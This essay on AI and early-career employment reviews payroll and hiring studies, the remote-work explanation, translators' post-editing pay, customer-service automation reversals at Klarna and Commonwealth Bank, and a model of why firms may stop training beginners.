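Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the best-known evidence on actual employment in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. They used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, and ranked occupations by exposure to AI. The August 2026 version follows the same firms up to June 2026.

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% gap in July 2025. People often misreport this gap as a 19% fall in employment. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

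The loss came from firms hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs. For young workers already in these jobs, the likelihood of leaving or losing them fell at least as much as it did for young workers elsewhere. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups. Young people who already had exposed jobs mostly kept their jobs and salaries, while people a year or two younger found fewer openings.

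Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young workers' employment fell where people mostly handed tasks over, but did not fall consistently where they mostly worked alongside Claude. This supports the idea that beginners lose work when a tool takes over their tasks, not just because they are young.

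Experience may protect graduates better than other workers. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs also appears among people in their late twenties. An experienced clerk may know a routine thoroughly and still have little to do once the tool handles it.

AI probably doesn't account for the whole 19%, because exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and part of the later decline was a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by about 30 percentage points since mid-2020, relative to the least exposed fifth. About 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its earlier level.

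Education matters even more. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths since November 2022, from 18 points to 9, and the smaller estimate is only borderline significant. The adjustment may remove the effect of a separate problem that affects graduates, or part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach.

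Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much larger in ADP's payroll data, at 13.2 points, than in the best national survey, the American Community Survey, where it was 2.2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's sample leans towards large firms and exposed occupations. However, the pattern does appear in government records. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, mainly because employers hired fewer of them.

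### Remote work and other explanations

Iscenko and Millet (2026), in a critique of the payroll study, raised interest rates as an early alternative explanation. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect employment overall but don't explain why beginners did so much worse. Their latest results support this, showing a gap of 18 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. However, the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and may not suit office work.

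Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for reduced hiring of beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when they work remotely, so firms that allow remote work have less reason to hire them. The occupations that went remote are largely those exposed to AI, so the two causes are easy to confuse.

They examined 243 million new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. For each kind of exposure, they estimated how much further the share of hires going to juniors fell in occupations that were one standard deviation more exposed:

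| Exposure | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.88 points | −1.57 points |
| AI | −1.59 points | −0.45 points |

Remote work and AI each look like a plausible cause of the shift away from junior workers, but when the two are considered together, remote work keeps most of its effect and AI loses most of its own. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also shifted further away from juniors than similar firms that hadn't. Lambert and Schindler had no equally good measure of which firms had adopted AI. They don't rule out large effects of AI on jobs, and their data stop in 2025, before most of the adoption of AI agents.

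Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data but, unlike the first study, found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. Neither result clearly overturns the other, because the first study defines "junior" by job titles and career histories while the second uses age, and the online profiles behind the first may miss some workers.

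Unemployment figures look more reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August 2026, when a new class of American graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking didn't change the result.

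Unemployment can stay steady even when exposed occupations have fewer openings. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst but now manages a restaurant still counts as employed. In the payroll data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline elsewhere.

Young graduates' job prospects had worsened before that summer. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, puts new graduates' unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes this to a weak market in which few people change jobs. Such a market hurts beginners even if no employer replaces anyone with AI, because they depend on openings more than people who already have jobs do.

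German evidence is similarly mixed. Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker (2026), in *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?*, found no general fall in employment from AI, but did find a negative effect among people in their twenties. The effect has been growing but is small compared with that of the economic downturn, and it isn't statistically significant once they account for remote work and the recession. IAB's press release, *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026), nevertheless describes people starting their careers as increasingly affected.

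### How to tell the explanations apart

Jobs that are exposed to only one of the two influences are the most useful comparison:

| Kind of job | If AI is the cause | If remote work is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI, done on site (receptionists, file clerks) | Fewer beginners | Little change |
| Less exposed, possible from home (family therapists, lawyers) | Little change | Fewer beginners |

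Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in exposed occupations even among jobs that people can't do from home, which is hard to explain by remote work alone. But each group contains few occupations, so a few large ones could drive the result.

Another test is whether firms that call their staff back to the office start hiring beginners again, as they should if remote work is the problem, whatever AI they use. Ideally, researchers would also compare firms that got the same AI tool at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Comparing adopters with non-adopters is not enough, because a firm may buy AI after it has decided to shrink.

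None of these tests would establish that errors protected the experienced workers. Firms may have kept them for their clients, their knowledge of the business or the cost of dismissing them. To test the argument from errors, researchers would need to compare occupations that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much damage an uncaught mistake does and how much skill it takes to find one. If the argument is right, experienced workers should do best where mistakes do the most damage and take the most skill to find. The payroll and hiring studies don't measure that damage or skill.

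On current evidence, AI has probably reduced openings for beginners in exposed occupations, but by less than the headline figure of 19%. Remote work and a slow job market probably account for much of the rest.

### Translators

Translation is a hard case for the argument because machines have made obvious translation errors for decades, and clients have long paid people to correct them, work known in the trade as post-editing.

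Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes, in *Lost in Translation* (2025), compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Where Google Translate use rose by one percentage point more, translator employment grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that the occupation would have added more than 28,000 additional jobs without machine translation. The exact number is uncertain because places that use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways, such as immigration. But much of this period came before ChatGPT, when the software was considerably worse than it is now, and its errors still didn't prevent the loss, which consisted largely of jobs that were never created.

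Translators who stay in work can lose pay instead. Suppose a translator charges 12 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day, which earns her $300. An agency then offers 6 cents a word to correct machine output. Her daily income depends on how bad that output is:

| Work | Words a day | Daily income |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 2,500 | $300 |
| Correcting good machine output | 5,000 | $300 |
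| Correcting mediocre output | 4,000 | $240 |
| Correcting poor output | 3,000 | $180 |

When a translator is paid a fixed rate per word to correct machine output, every extra error lowers her hourly pay, even though nobody would need her if the output were perfect. She also earns more per hour if she corrects less carefully. In the earlier calculations, the employer paid for checking time, so it had a reason to buy a better tool. Here the agency has much less reason to, because it pays her the same however long the corrections take.

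The rates in this example are made up, but translators do report both kinds of loss. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The survey also can't separate lower rates from fewer commissions, and only fewer commissions count as displacement.

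Machine translation errors probably protect translators most where a mistake could do serious harm and the client can't spot it, as in a contract or the instructions for a drug. A restaurant that wants its menu in English can tolerate an odd phrase. Beginners used to learn on simple, low-stakes texts like menus, which are also the easiest to leave to the machine unchecked.

### Customer service: cuts and rehiring

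Some employers have replaced customer-service staff with AI and then changed their minds, which people often take as proof that errors bring jobs back. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in the first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again.

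The new jobs differed from the old ones. Klarna planned for people to work remotely and, like Uber drivers, choose when to log in. Many of the earlier agents had worked for outside contractors, so Klarna could reduce their numbers without dismissing its own employees. Klarna also kept the assistant, and by late 2025 credited it with the work of about 850 agents. The errors created some demand for people, but there is no sign that those who had lost their jobs got them back.

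Commonwealth Bank of Australia came closer to a real reversal. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a voice bot was reducing the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs weren't redundant and offered the workers the chance to stay. These workers had a union that could challenge the bank's figures within weeks, which outsourced agents in other countries rarely have.

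These cases can easily get too much weight, because a company that regrets its cuts makes a better story than one that doesn't. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let the company cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

Workers can lose their jobs before an employer discovers that it has overestimated its automation. A hypothetical call centre receives 10,000 enquiries a week and employs 40 agents, who can each handle 250. A bot seems to resolve 75% of enquiries, so the company keeps only ten agents for the rest. But a third of the customers whose problems the bot seemed to resolve come back, which adds 2,500 enquiries a week, and the company needs ten more agents to handle them.

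Until the company hires ten more agents, it saves 400 hours of wages a week. If each returning customer wastes half an hour, customers lose 1,250 hours. The remaining agents face twice the work they can handle, and most of the callers are already annoyed. The thirty people who lost their jobs individually lose the most, and the company may not choose any of them when it recruits.

The company ends up with 20 jobs, down from 40. Ten of those 20 exist because the bot makes errors, but the errors protect a dismissed agent only if she gets her job back. She would have been better off if the company had tested the bot properly before dismissing anyone.

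### Who will check the work later

Experienced workers are valuable as checkers partly because they once did the simple tasks that tools now do. Rost and Stephany warn that firms may cut off their own supply of experienced staff by automating the work that beginners learn from. Bainbridge raised the same worry about industrial plants in 1983.

A firm can see this coming and still decide not to train anyone. Lambert and Schindler include the reason in their model of hiring. In words, their formula for what a beginner is worth to a firm is:

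value of a beginner = (yearly surplus now + λ × value of an experienced worker) ÷ (r + λ + δ)

The yearly surplus is what the beginner produces, minus her pay and the cost of colleagues' time spent supervising her. λ is the rate at which beginners become experienced, r is the interest rate, and δ is the rate at which beginners leave. Suppose that r is 5%, δ is 15%, a quarter of beginners become experienced each year, and an experienced worker is worth $100,000 to the firm beyond what it pays her. Here is how the value changes:

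| Situation | Beginner's surplus each year | Value of a beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner does useful simple tasks in the office | $5,000 | $67,000 |
| Remote work halves the speed of learning | $5,000 | $54,000 |
| AI takes the simple tasks | −$20,000 | $11,000 |
| AI takes the simple tasks, and remote work halves the speed of learning | −$20,000 | −$23,000 |
| AI takes the simple tasks, and rivals hire away trained staff, which halves their value to the firm | −$20,000 | −$17,000 |

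With these numbers, neither AI nor remote work alone would stop the firm from hiring beginners, but the two together would. If something like this is happening, the decline may not have a single cause.

The last row describes a long-standing problem in the economics of training. Beginners used to cover much of the cost of their training by doing simple tasks. Without those tasks, the firm has to pay for the training, and a competitor can then offer the trained worker a better salary. Each firm would therefore prefer that others train the experienced checkers it needs. A shortage of checkers makes this worse, because rivals then bid harder for the ones a firm has trained.

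Beginners could instead start on complex work, which the German managers were less willing to give to AI. But they would need to have learned judgement before their first day, and employers seem to be responding by asking for more experience, as they did in junior software vacancies. A more promising method would be to have beginners check AI output in which the employer has planted errors. They would find out immediately what they had missed, and no customer would be harmed. This would still cost money, and nobody has established that people can learn to find errors as well this way as by doing the work themselves.

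In some professions, funding for training already doesn't depend on how useful beginners are. American hospitals, for instance, receive public money towards training new doctors. Governments could extend this to other occupations, or make all firms in an industry contribute so that firms that train workers don't subsidise competitors that hire them away. Either policy would protect the route into an occupation more directly than automation's errors can.

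Firms may not notice a shortage of experienced workers for years. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 experienced workers, of whom 4% leave each year. Beginners need five years to become experienced and half of them drop out, so the occupation has to recruit 80 a year to replace those who leave. If recruitment halves, the number of experienced workers stays the same for five years, because earlier recruits are still finishing their training. It falls to about 910 after ten years and about 830 after fifteen. An employer that began training people only when the shortage appeared would wait another five years for the first of them to become experienced.

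Whether 830 are too few depends on how much checking people still have to do. If tests and AI reviewers have taken over most of it by then, the occupation may have more experienced workers than it needs, and any additional beginners firms had hired would have trained for jobs that no longer exist. If people still have to catch the errors, the remaining experts will be able to charge a great deal, which gives employers another reason to find ways to do without them.
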